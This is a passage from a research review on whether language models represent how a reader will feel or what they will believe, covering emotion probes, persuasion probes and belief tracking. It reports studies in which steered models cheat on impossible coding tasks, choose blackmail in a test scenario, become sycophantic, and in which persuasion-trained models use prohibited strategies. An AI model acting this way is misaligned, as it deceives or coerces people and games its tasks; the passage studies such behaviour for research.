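Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested whether the user's turn depended on the answer before it. They cut off the last quarter of each answer, or the last 25 tokens if that was more. On the maths problems, the rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 0.0% to 24.2% for the larger gpt-oss model, but stayed at zero for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of GLM-4.7's follow-ups was "Complete your answer." So some models can respond, in the user's role, to a change in *r*. But asking for the rest of an answer requires noticing that the text is incomplete, which is little evidence about whether the model represents what a reader would believe or feel.

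The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns, using about 5,000 examples built from 200 maths problems. One version imitated the examples, with the loss restricted to the assistant's turns. Its follow-up rate on instruction following rose from 1.0% to 48.0%, but its maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. The other version used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how simulated conversations continued. Its follow-up rate reached 10.0%, and its maths accuracy rose to 67.4%. Neither version was trained directly to write user turns, so masking the user's words does not prevent a model from getting better at producing them. One possible reason is that a model learns from multi-turn examples that conversations continue, whereas a model trained mostly on single questions and answers will predict a new question after the marker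 for the user's turn.

That possibility also makes the low rates weaker evidence about the activations. A model might represent the reader's likely reaction while it writes the answer and then fail to express it, because nothing after pretraining rewarded it for writing as the user. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept this and limit their claims to what models produce. Two of their results support the objection. The rise at higher temperature shows that the models already assigned some probability to plausible reactions. And before its extra training, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote genuine follow-ups in 36.7% of a set of health conversations, compared with 2% or less on the benchmarks. Someone who gets the right answer to a maths problem may have nothing to add, so a low follow-up rate there is partly realistic.

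However, the objection only removes a reason to think that the forecast is absent, which is not evidence that a model makes one. A high rate would not have settled the matter either, because a model might work out the user's reaction only after finishing its answer.

### Where the reply and the reader's state come apart

The relation between *u′* and *s′* determines how much of the reader a next-turn predictor needs to represent. The probability of a reply is an average over the states that might lie behind it:

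*p*(*u′* | *c*, *r*) = Σ*ₛ′* *p*(*u′* | *s′*, *c*, *r*) *p*(*s′* | *c*, *r*)

Training on replies can teach a model to forecast *s′* when different states lead to different words, because estimating the state then helps to predict the reply. But telling two states apart never lowers the loss if both lead to the same words with the same probabilities, in the next reply and in everything the reader writes later.

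Politeness causes this. Suppose 100 cryptocurrency users receive the candid warning. It convinces 70, and 63 of those write back to say thanks. Of the 30 it doesn't convince, 24 also say thanks. Predicting all 87 thank-you messages would give a model very little information about who was convinced, because 72% of the users who said thanks were convinced, compared with 70% of all users.

Some readers never reply. One closes the window because the warning settled the question, another because the warning insulted them. A forecast of *s′* would distinguish these two readers, which even a perfect forecast of *u′* could not do, because both conversation logs end after the answer.

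Beliefs can also change without any sign in the next message. A user might read the warning, ask how to report cryptocurrency gains on a tax return, and move half the money into bonds a week later. A model could predict the tax question from the topic alone. If the change of mind showed up in a later message, pretraining on long conversations would offer some reward for anticipating it. But it might never appear in any text.

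Researchers need to ask people what they are thinking to find out how often real replies hide the reader's state. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choosing. During the chat, participants wrote notes, which the models never saw, about why they sent a message and how they reacted to an answer. The 10,174 notes include reactions written soon after an answer, and these are about as close to labels for *s′* as any large collection of chats offers.

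A language model rated how much of each reaction the user's next message expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it). The average was 2.00, or minimal overlap. This score somewhat exaggerates the gap between reactions and messages, because a request to continue can imply satisfaction without stating it. The gap is clearer for dissatisfaction, which appeared 1,000 times in the notes but only 450 times in the messages from the same conversations. Users mostly extended the task, whatever their reaction. A model trained only on messages would therefore miss many disappointments, and would often correctly predict a routine next request from a disappointed user.

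A user asked for a three-day workout plan and received it along with unrequested advice on nutrition, cardio and progress. The user's private reaction was "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition," but they then asked for a five-day diet. Given the conversation and this message, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inferred that the user was satisfied. Another user, who wanted a quick meal before the gym, privately admired the detail of the answer and then wrote that they had no microwave. From that message, GPT-5.4 inferred that this user was partly disappointed with the answer. In both cases, a correct prediction of the next message would have supported the wrong conclusion about the reader.

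Across the dataset, three leading models described the user's reaction, with access to the next message where there was one. Their descriptions averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real notes. The notes are specific, so a model that correctly inferred "pleased" but missed the reason would lose points, and the score doesn't measure how often models confused pleasure with annoyance. It does suggest that much of the reaction can't be determined from the visible conversation. The models' written guesses also don't show what their activations contained.

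Knowing the reader's thoughts helps to predict the reply, but the two are not interchangeable. With the conversation alone, the models' predictions of the next message scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real one. When Jin and colleagues added the user's notes, including the reaction to the latest answer, the score rose to 30.6. Some thoughts made the predictions worse. One aspiring pianist noted that the answers had too many bullet points, and Gemini predicted a complaint about formatting, but the user actually asked for advice on jazz and classical music.

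Probes trained on these notes would still need the usual controls. Of the recorded reactions, 72.2% were explicitly positive, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting a positive reaction. The positive share also rose from 67% early in conversations to 79% late in them, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting how far along a conversation was. Asking people to write down their reactions may also sharpen opinions they would otherwise hardly have formed. The notes contain only what participants were aware of thinking, so a belief that shifted without the reader noticing would be missing from both the message and the note.

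## Emotion probes and the other speaker's feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic have come closest so far to measuring how a model represents a reader's feelings during the model's own turn. They found the user's emotion represented in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model processed the assistant's side of a conversation, along directions distinct from those for the assistant's own emotion. But their labels don't distinguish how the user already feels from how the user will feel after reading the reply, so it is unclear which of these the directions encode.

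### Vectors from short stories

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, where the emotion should be apparent. If *a*ₑ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion *e*, and *ā* is the average over all emotions, then the emotion vector is

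*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − *ā*

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers also ran emotionless dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which its activations varied, and removed these directions from *v*ₑ. They measured an emotion at a given token by how strongly the activation there pointed along *v*ₑ, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

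The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. At 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. The user reported no fear, so the reading can't be the mood they expressed. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation. It could also be a forecast of the user's fright on learning that the dose is dangerous, but their interpretation is simpler because the danger doesn't depend on what the assistant says next.

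### The assistant's tone before the reply

In most conversations, the user's emotion resembles the emotion of a suitable reply, so the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In others, the user dismisses chest pains or complains that the assistant's last answer was useless. Probe readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the colon after "Assistant" (*r* = 0.11). The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases.

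The model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply. The average reading over these tokens correlated at 0.87 with the reading at the colon and at 0.59 with the reading on the user's message. The cryptocurrency reply, for example, began by expressing concern about the decision. The sample is only eight prompts, and the three correlations are barely compatible. If the message and colon readings correlate at 0.11, and the colon and reply readings at 0.87, the message and reply readings can't correlate above about 0.59. The figures may therefore come from different subsets of the readings.

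The result shows that the model prepares the tone of its reply, which fits the evidence that activations contain information about text the model hasn't written yet. It doesn't show that the model predicts the reader's reaction. On prompts like these, a probe that detected only the tone could appear to detect such a prediction, because a warning written in a worried tone tends to worry the reader.

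### Present speaker and other speaker

A second experiment varied the two speakers' emotions independently. A model wrote dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. The researchers averaged the activations separately over the human's turns and the assistant's turns, and grouped them by either speaker's emotion. This gave four kinds of vector for every emotion:

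| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Read on the human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Read on the assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two kinds of present-speaker vector were very similar, and so were the two kinds of other-speaker vector. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The vectors from the stories were more similar to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors.

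The researchers got much the same vectors for both sets when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The model seems to represent emotions by whose turn it is, using the same directions for any pair of speakers rather than separate ones for the user and the assistant.

The vectors for the human's emotion on the assistant's turns matter most here, because they concern the reader's emotion while the model is processing the reply. They also avoid the main weakness of the eight prompts. The dialogue prompts paired emotions at random, so an angry user was as likely to be paired with a cheerful assistant as with a gloomy one, and the assistant's tone should not have revealed the user's emotion.

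### Whose reaction the vectors contain

Sofroniew and colleagues add that the other-speaker vectors seem to contain an element of how the present speaker might react. During the assistant's turn, the assistant is the present speaker, so the vector would contain the assistant's reaction to the user's emotion. A representation of the reply's anticipated effect would have to contain the user's reaction to the assistant instead. Something like that might exist on the user's turn, when the roles are reversed, but by then the reply is finished.

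The researchers tested their idea by steering the model's answers to the message "Hi, Claude." Steering with the present-speaker vector for "desperate" made the assistant sound desperate itself, begging to leave because a son was sick. The other-speaker vectors often made it respond to someone else's emotion. With "angry", the assistant apologised for the inconvenience, and with "nervous", it wrote "Don't worry, I'm here to help." Some results made little sense, such as the assistant welcoming the user to a luxury car dealership when steered with "surprised".

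The geometry of the vectors gave similar hints. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36 (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal). The closest to "the other speaker is afraid" was "valiant", but "paranoid" and "afraid" were also among the closest, which could mean the vector partly encodes fear spreading from one speaker to the other. The closest to "the other speaker is happy" included "disgusted" and "horrified", which are not obvious reactions to happiness.

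Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with lower arousal in the other (*r* = −0.47), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may be balancing the intensity of a conversation. They also warn that the dialogues could have produced the pattern. The model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions made a plausible pair, so the vector for the user's anger could include some of the assistant's usual reaction to anger.

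Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't require the model to predict the reader's reaction, because a model can learn to apologise to angry people without estimating how the apology will affect them.

### Why constant moods cannot reveal a forecast

The prompt for these dialogues gave each character one emotion and asked for 6 to 10 exchanges that made both emotions very clear. An angry user was therefore supposed to be angry before every reply and after it. In the notation used here, *s* and *s′* always had the same label. The other-speaker vector for the user's emotion *e* is

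*o*ₑ = mean(*h* | assistant's turn, user feels *e*) − mean(*h* | assistant's turn)

and it comes out the same whether "feels *e*" refers to the moment before the reply or the moment after. An encoding of present anger, expected anger or a mixture of the two would all fit the data equally well. The dialogues may even discourage a distinctive forecast. After several exchanges in which nothing the assistant says improves the user's mood, the best prediction is that the mood will continue.

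The vectors might still behave differently on new conversations. Researchers could measure the existing vector for an excited other speaker during a candid warning and a flattering reply to the same cryptocurrency user. A drop during the warning might reflect the user's expected disappointment, but the warning's sober wording could also cause it.

### Brief readings and the search for a lasting mood

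The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words or the next few, whereas a forecast that guides a whole reply might have to remain available throughout it. In 16 test passages, two people felt different emotions. When a later phrase referred back to one of them, the reading for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's stayed low. The model appears to retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant again.

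Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting representation of a character's mood. They generated passages that first described how a character felt, then showed the character expressing the feeling, hiding it, or talking or writing about something else. A classifier predicted the emotion from 15 options using activations on the character's own words. Its accuracy ranged from 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic to 83% when the character discussed someone else's emotions, compared with 7% for guessing.

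The classifier could have achieved these good scores by picking up the emotion from the introductions, which stated it outright. When the researchers ran the classifier over ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion, and readings were very low overall. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting mood exists in the model, it may take a form that a linear probe misses, or remain stored at earlier tokens until the model uses it.

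A model might likewise forecast the reader's reaction only at the few points where it affects the wording, such as just before "I know this is hard to hear." The experiment with two speakers averaged over entire turns, which would dilute such a brief signal. Its failure to find a forecast is therefore only weak evidence that models don't make one.

The search did find vectors for emotions that a character has reason to feel but doesn't show. The one for anger responds to phrases such as "it's okay" from someone who is probably furious, so it could help identify an angry user who sends a polite thank-you. However, steering with these vectors usually makes characters deny the emotion, so they seem to represent the concealment more than the hidden feeling. The thank-you also comes after the model's reply, so a reading on it wouldn't show whether the model had anticipated the user's reaction.

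### Steering towards flattery

Steering with the story-based vectors changed what Claude did. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and steered with "blissful" on the words describing an activity. This raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, while "hostile" lowered it by 303. When they steered with "desperate", Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks about 5% of the time at the most negative setting and about 70% at the most positive. In one such transcript, the text showed no clear sign of desperation, so the vectors can affect decisions without visibly changing the tone.

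*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that such effects do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in the way that defines emotion in living things. This objection concerns the model's own emotions, but the effects on sycophancy are relevant to how a model treats its reader.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. One user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Normally, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added, it encouraged the user to see the paintings as a gift and to paint "with intention". With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly, and with "calm" subtracted, it said the user was having a mental breakdown.

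These vectors resemble the present-speaker ones, so the natural reading is that a warmer assistant agrees more. That could happen without the model expecting agreement to please the user. Steering with the other-speaker vectors on the same prompts would tell us more about the reader's role, since the greeting "Hi, Claude." gave the assistant no claim to endorse or reject. Even then, an effect might only mean that the model responds to what it takes the user's current mood to be.

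### Replications on open models

Emotion vectors in other models have a similar basic layout. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, made emotion vectors for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The best correlations in the open models were 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal replicated less well. Its correlation was 0.66 in Claude, but in the open models it reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, so the choice of stories affects what the vectors capture.

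Steering has given less consistent results. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B with the full 205,200 stories. The vectors picked out the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios and predicted the model's preferences. But steering with the vectors that went with preferred activities lowered preference in Llama (*r* = −0.96), whereas it had raised preference in Claude (*r* = 0.85).

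Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, because positive steering strongly suppressed unsafe activities. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found strong effects on preference only in the middle layers. The changes in Llama were tiny, at most about 5 Elo points.

*Gemotions*, a replication on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, tested a scenario in which an AI can blackmail an employee. The model chose blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 89% when steered toward "desperate" and 82% when steered toward "calm". Each condition had 100 trials, so chance could explain these differences. In a similar scenario, steering Claude toward "desperate" raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

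The link between warmth and flattery has replicated better in other models. *The Geometry of Yes* reports steering Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B with the average of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" vectors, using prompts on subjects including delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's answers and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic, and positive steering raised the rate in both. Negative steering made Qwen somewhat harsher but never made Gemma harsh, so the trade-off found in Claude isn't universal. A further experiment tested whether approval-seeking explains the effect.

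All four replications built their vectors from stories. Their results support the claims that models represent emotions and that warmth can encourage flattery, but the other-speaker vectors remain untested outside Claude.

### A dataset in which moods change

A better test needs conversations in which different replies leave the same user in different moods, and each mood has to follow from the user and the reply. If the existing prompt were changed to give the user one random emotion before the reply and another after it, activations during the reply couldn't predict the second emotion unless the model writing the dialogue had revealed it in the reply.

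Researchers could instead start with one message, such as the cryptocurrency announcement, and attach several replies to it. People in a similar position would read the replies and report how each one made them feel. A language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but they would then show only what a model can infer from the text. The researchers would record activations during the reply, before any reaction appears in the conversation, and compute a vector for the later mood among users who started in the same state:

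*m*ₑ = mean(*h* | assistant's turn, *s*, *s′* = *e*) − mean(*h* | assistant's turn, *s*)

The subtraction cancels the user's current mood but not the tone of the reply, so the dataset would also need users who react differently to the same reply, such as one who is alarmed by the warning and one who is relieved by it.

The researchers could then compare *m*ₑ with the vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found. If the vector for later worry matched the present-speaker vector for worry, it would probably be detecting the assistant's tone. If it matched the other-speaker vector and still distinguished the alarmed user from the relieved one during the same warning, then the directions already found in Claude would represent how the reader will feel as well as present emotions.

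## Persuasion probes and changes of belief

A reader's beliefs belong to *s* and *s′* just as their feelings do, and persuasion is a change in those beliefs. Let *b* be how strongly the reader accepts a claim before the response, from 0 to 1, and *b′* how strongly they accept it afterwards. The response has persuaded them by

Δ = *d*(*b′* − *b*)

where *d* is 1 if the response argues for the claim and −1 if it argues against it. If the warning lowers the cryptocurrency user's confidence in the investment from 0.9 to 0.6, Δ is 0.3.

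A persuasion probe could detect that the model is trying to persuade, that the reader has changed their mind, or that the model predicts they will. An attempt to persuade is a property of *r*, so anyone can look for it in the text. A change that has already happened often shows in the reader's next message. Only the prediction would count as an anticipated-effect representation, and researchers would have to find it before the reader answers.

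Detecting attempts at persuasion is a poor way to detect changes of belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to look for manipulative cues in conversations about public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most frequent cues, but people exposed to them were less likely to move towards the position of the model they talked to. Maligning other groups was associated with more belief change. In these conversations, a probe that detected appeals to fear would have been a negative indicator of persuasion.

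### A probe for successful persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, the main probing study of persuasion, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on activations from layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 per class, in which one character tries to persuade another (the persuadee). For example, a teacher asks a principal to adopt a new teaching method. One probe distinguished successful from failed persuasion. Others classified the persuader's strategy as logical, emotional or based on credibility, and estimated the persuadee's personality.

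The prompts fixed the outcome of each training conversation in advance. One instructed the principal to become more and more convinced and not to reveal a decision before a set point. The teacher's arguments could not change whether the principal agreed, so the probe could learn how the principal expresses agreement but had little opportunity to learn which arguments work.

Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probe on two other datasets. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between GPT models, typically ten turns long. In PersuasionforGood, one person asks another to donate to the charity Save the Children over about 20 turns, and each conversation is labeled by whether the second person decided to donate. Most conversations in both datasets ended in success, so the researchers added failures written by GPT-4.1. They showed Llama only the first *k* turns of each conversation and measured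 the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing).

On the 401 PersuasionforGood conversations, the probe did best after turns 8, 10 and 12, and worse near the beginning and end. On the 186 DailyPersuasion conversations, it did poorly until the last few turns and reached a perfect score at the second-to-last turn.

The decline towards the end of the human conversations is surprising, because the model has more information by then. One transcript suggests that the probe had partly learned to detect friendliness, which is a serious weakness because polite people often hide what they think. In it, a persuadee says "I just can't see doing that" at turn 16 and explains at turn 18 that they choose their own charities. The probe's estimate of success drops sharply at the refusal, then rises at turns 19 and 20, when the two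 speakers wish each other a good day.

### Before or after the persuadee's answer

In PersuasionforGood, the persuader speaks on odd turns and the persuadee on even ones, which means the probe did best just after the persuadee had spoken. If the model forecasts an argument's effect, that forecast should already be available when the argument ends, at turn 7, 9 or 11. Comparing the two kinds of turn isn't entirely fair, because the sample training conversations end with the persuadee's decision, so the probe may perform poorly on persuader turns. Still, the result can be explained without assuming that the model forecasts the persuadee's reaction.

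The peak sometimes comes before the final decision, though. In the transcripts in Jaipersaud and colleagues' appendices, one donor commits at turn 10 and another only at turn 18, while a third person declines at turn 4. So some persuadees had not decided by turn 8, though many had already shown which way they were leaning. The donor who committed at turn 18 had said at turn 6 that they felt sorry for unlucky people and wanted to help. A probe can use such remarks to predict a donation without estimating the effect of the next argument.

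The perfect score on DailyPersuasion looks more like a forecast, because the persuadee usually agrees in the final turn. But some of these conversations end with a closing remark from the persuader, so the persuadee accepts in the second-to-last turn. In others, the persuadee has already softened by then. One persuadee, asked to volunteer at a food bank, calls the idea "more doable" two turns before agreeing. In a separate test, the researchers removed the last turn of each conversation, and accuracy stayed at 95%. However, the precision and recall they report imply that more than nine in ten of those conversations ended in persuasion, so always answering "persuaded" would have scored about as well.

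The personality probes made earlier predictions. At turns 3 to 5, very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism identified a large share of the people who would not donate, with few false positives. However, these traits belong to *s*. Some people had also already refused by then, which probably lowered the probe's agreeableness scores for them. High agreeableness and low neuroticism did not reliably identify the people who would donate.

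Asking Llama directly whether the persuadee had been persuaded gave peaks at nearly the same turns as the probe, so much of the signal is available from the text. A text-only baseline would test this more thoroughly. Llama also only read transcripts that people or GPT models had produced, so its activations show what a bystander can infer from a conversation, whereas a forecast of the reader's reaction would be in the model that chose the arguments. Jaipersaud and colleagues used Llama as a stand-in for convenience, and expect their method to be most useful on a model that is doing the persuading.

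*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) probes the model being persuaded. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, then switched to a wrong option when the prompt included an appeal for it. The probes distinguish the correct option from the promoted one in the models' activations. This is a direct way to study a change of belief that has happened, but it works only when the reader is a language model.

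### Beliefs of characters in stories

Research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want, has looked for unstated beliefs. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, then Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she still believes the marble is there.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, a component that lets a token's activation draw on earlier tokens. The probes were trained to predict what the main character of a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's belief. Most did no better than the baseline on the character's belief, but some heads carried both. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models also represent the all-knowing perspective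 more stably, while their representation of other people's beliefs can change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

The model may also work out a character's belief only when it needs to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters change the states of two objects, sometimes without seeing each other act. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model first retrieves an internal identifier for the relevant state, then uses it to retrieve the word for that state. If one character could see the other, the model also looks up what the other did. A probe at a single token before the reply could miss a forecast of the reader's reaction that the model computes this way.

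A probe that successfully detects beliefs may not be detecting something specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with outdated photographs and with copied variables in Python code. A photograph still shows a marble in the basket after someone moves it, and a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads tracked all three. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 heads that mattered for false beliefs while the model processed belief stories. Directions taken from the photograph task shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits (units of log-probability), compared with 20.9 for directions from the belief task and 15.6 for directions from code.

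These heads appear to detect that a record no longer matches the world. In the cryptocurrency chat, such a signal might be active because the user's optimism conflicts with the facts in the warning. It would be equally active whether the user was about to accept or dismiss the warning. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

Models also confuse other people's beliefs with facts they have learned. In an example from *Mechanist* (2026), a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and is told that James believes it is in Los Angeles. It may then give Los Angeles as the real location, or New Jersey as James's belief. The study found such errors in GPT, Gemini and Claude models as well as in smaller open ones. A probe for what the reader will believe could likewise be detecting what the model represents as true. The two would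 match whenever an honest answer convinces the reader.

To extend these probes from characters to readers, researchers would need labels from readers themselves. In the stories, a character's beliefs follow from what they saw, so the text determines the correct label. But someone who reads a warning may not believe it. Their new belief depends on how sure they were before, how good the argument is and how much they trust the assistant.

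Researchers could adapt the method in *CoSToM* (2026), which runs a dialogue through one copy of a model, inserts the resulting activation into a second copy, and asks the second copy what a participant believes, wants or intends. They could insert the activation from the end of the cryptocurrency warning and ask what the user will believe after reading it. But the second copy might work out the answer from information in the activation about the warning and the user, even if the first copy never predicted it.

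### Probes for the speaker's honesty and opinion

In practice, deception probes concern the speaker, even though deceiving someone means giving them a false belief. They grew out of classifiers that predict from activations whether a statement is true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early versions failed on simple negations, which suggested that they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

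Even a perfect deception probe would not detect a forecast of what the reader will believe, because whether a statement is dishonest depends on what the speaker says and what it takes to be true. Suppose the assistant tells the cryptocurrency user that the price cannot fall, although its activations indicate otherwise. The probe should give this a high score whether the user believes it or dismisses it, and it should give a low score to an honest warning, even one that completely changes the user's mind.

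Probes can also detect a model's own opinion. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used them to test whether open models represent, before answering, a request as agreeing or disagreeing with their own position. On questions of public policy, the model Ministral almost always followed the view the user leaned towards, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. If a model steers its advice towards its own opinion, such a probe might predict the direction in which readers' beliefs move, but it would not show that the model had estimated whether its advice would change those beliefs.

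### Beliefs recorded after every message

Most persuasion experiments measure people's beliefs only at the beginning and end of a conversation, so they can't show which message changed them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform where participants report their belief after every message from the persuader. Participants first rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or lower and against it otherwise. The data cover 255 conversations, most of them about four turns long. In 106 of them, the claim concerned a real decision the participant faced, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

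These ratings supply the measurements of belief before and after each message that the persuasion probes lacked. For the message at turn *t*, the previous rating *b*ₜ₋₁ measures the belief in *s*, and the next rating *b*ₜ measures the belief in *s′*. A researcher could train a probe on the activations at the end of the message to predict *b*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁. Predicting *b*ₜ alone would be too easy, because beliefs often persist. To look for the persuader's own forecast, the experiment would also need an open model as the persuader, since GPT-5's activations aren't public.

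Many of the labels would be close to zero. When the researchers grouped 84 of the belief records by shape, 44 participants moved an average of only 4 points out of 100 towards the persuader's side. The other 40 moved an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly drifted back. Because belief change varied over the conversation, any comparison should match messages by turn.

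The ratings are also self-reports, and repeated questions may themselves affect the answers, for example by encouraging people to stay consistent.

Having language models play the persuadees would be cheaper, but a probe trained on labels from them might learn that flat assertion changes minds. The same study tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or false. Against ordinary simulated persuadees, it ranked second of six persuaders, ahead of several leading models. It ranked first when the simulated persuadees were given extra information about how their beliefs were connected. With the study's own simulator, which updates an explicit network of beliefs after each message, the naive persuader ranked last.

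### Persuaders trained by reinforcement learning

A model trained to change beliefs seems the most likely to forecast them. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader according to how far the persuadee's attitude shifts after each argument. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a larger Qwen model that played the persuadees. Each persuadee had a hidden psychological profile, such as resistance to anything that feels like pressure.

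After each turn, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the conversation, including whether the persuadee was now more open to the proposal. The persuader never saw these questions or their answers. If *p*ₖ(yes) and *p*ₖ(no) are the probabilities the persuadee gives to the two answers to question *k*, its belief after turn *t* and the reward for that turn are

*B*ₜ = ⅓ Σₖ [*p*ₖ(yes) − *p*ₖ(no)]

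reward = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁)/2

The persuader also received a reward based on the final decision and a judge's score for its strategy. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the belief reward and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained persuaders. A version rewarded only for belief change won full acceptance in 19.2%, because the persuadees became more receptive without committing. The fully trained model also worked on persuadees not used in its training, with acceptance rates of 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

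Estimating how a message would change the persuadee's belief could help the model earn this reward, but so could following a good routine. The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment. That order might work on most persuadees without any prediction of how a particular one will respond. Liu and colleagues also masked the persuadee's replies and the answers to the three questions during training, so the persuader was never trained directly to predict either. They took their measurements from the persuadee's output probabilities and didn't probe the persuader's activations.

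*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding persuasion models only for the outcome led them to use effective but prohibited strategies, even when they had acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning.

A persuader's success with real people doesn't show that it forecasts their beliefs. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, in a game where a persuader promotes one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. Revealing two particular facts makes the target prefer the persuader's proposal, but revealing every fact makes the target prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to work out how each fact will affect that target.

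The first targets were bots that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it did very well. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, whereas human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. With human targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, although the difference was statistically clear only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. The researchers conclude that rhetoric can persuade people without this kind of planning. The good result with visible information suggests that o3 can predict the effect of a fact when it is told enough about the target. However, a reasoning model may do this in its written reasoning, and the researchers didn't examine activations.

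The training setup of Liu and colleagues would make it fairly easy to study a persuader's activations. It produces a belief score after every turn and runs each training scenario four times. In the first turn of these runs, only the persuader's message differs. Researchers could read the persuader's activations at the end of that message and test whether they predict which version will change the persuadee's belief most. If the trained persuader's activations predicted this better than those of the original Qwen model on the same messages, training would have added information about the effect of an argument. Researchers would then need to test the messages on people.

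## Predicted approval and expected reward

Developers rarely train chat models to change people's beliefs, but they routinely train them to win approval. Being able to predict approval would therefore be useful to a model during training. But a probe that separates well-received answers from badly received ones may be detecting the quality of the answer, the model's confidence that the answer is correct, the score a reward model would give it, or how much a particular reader will like it.

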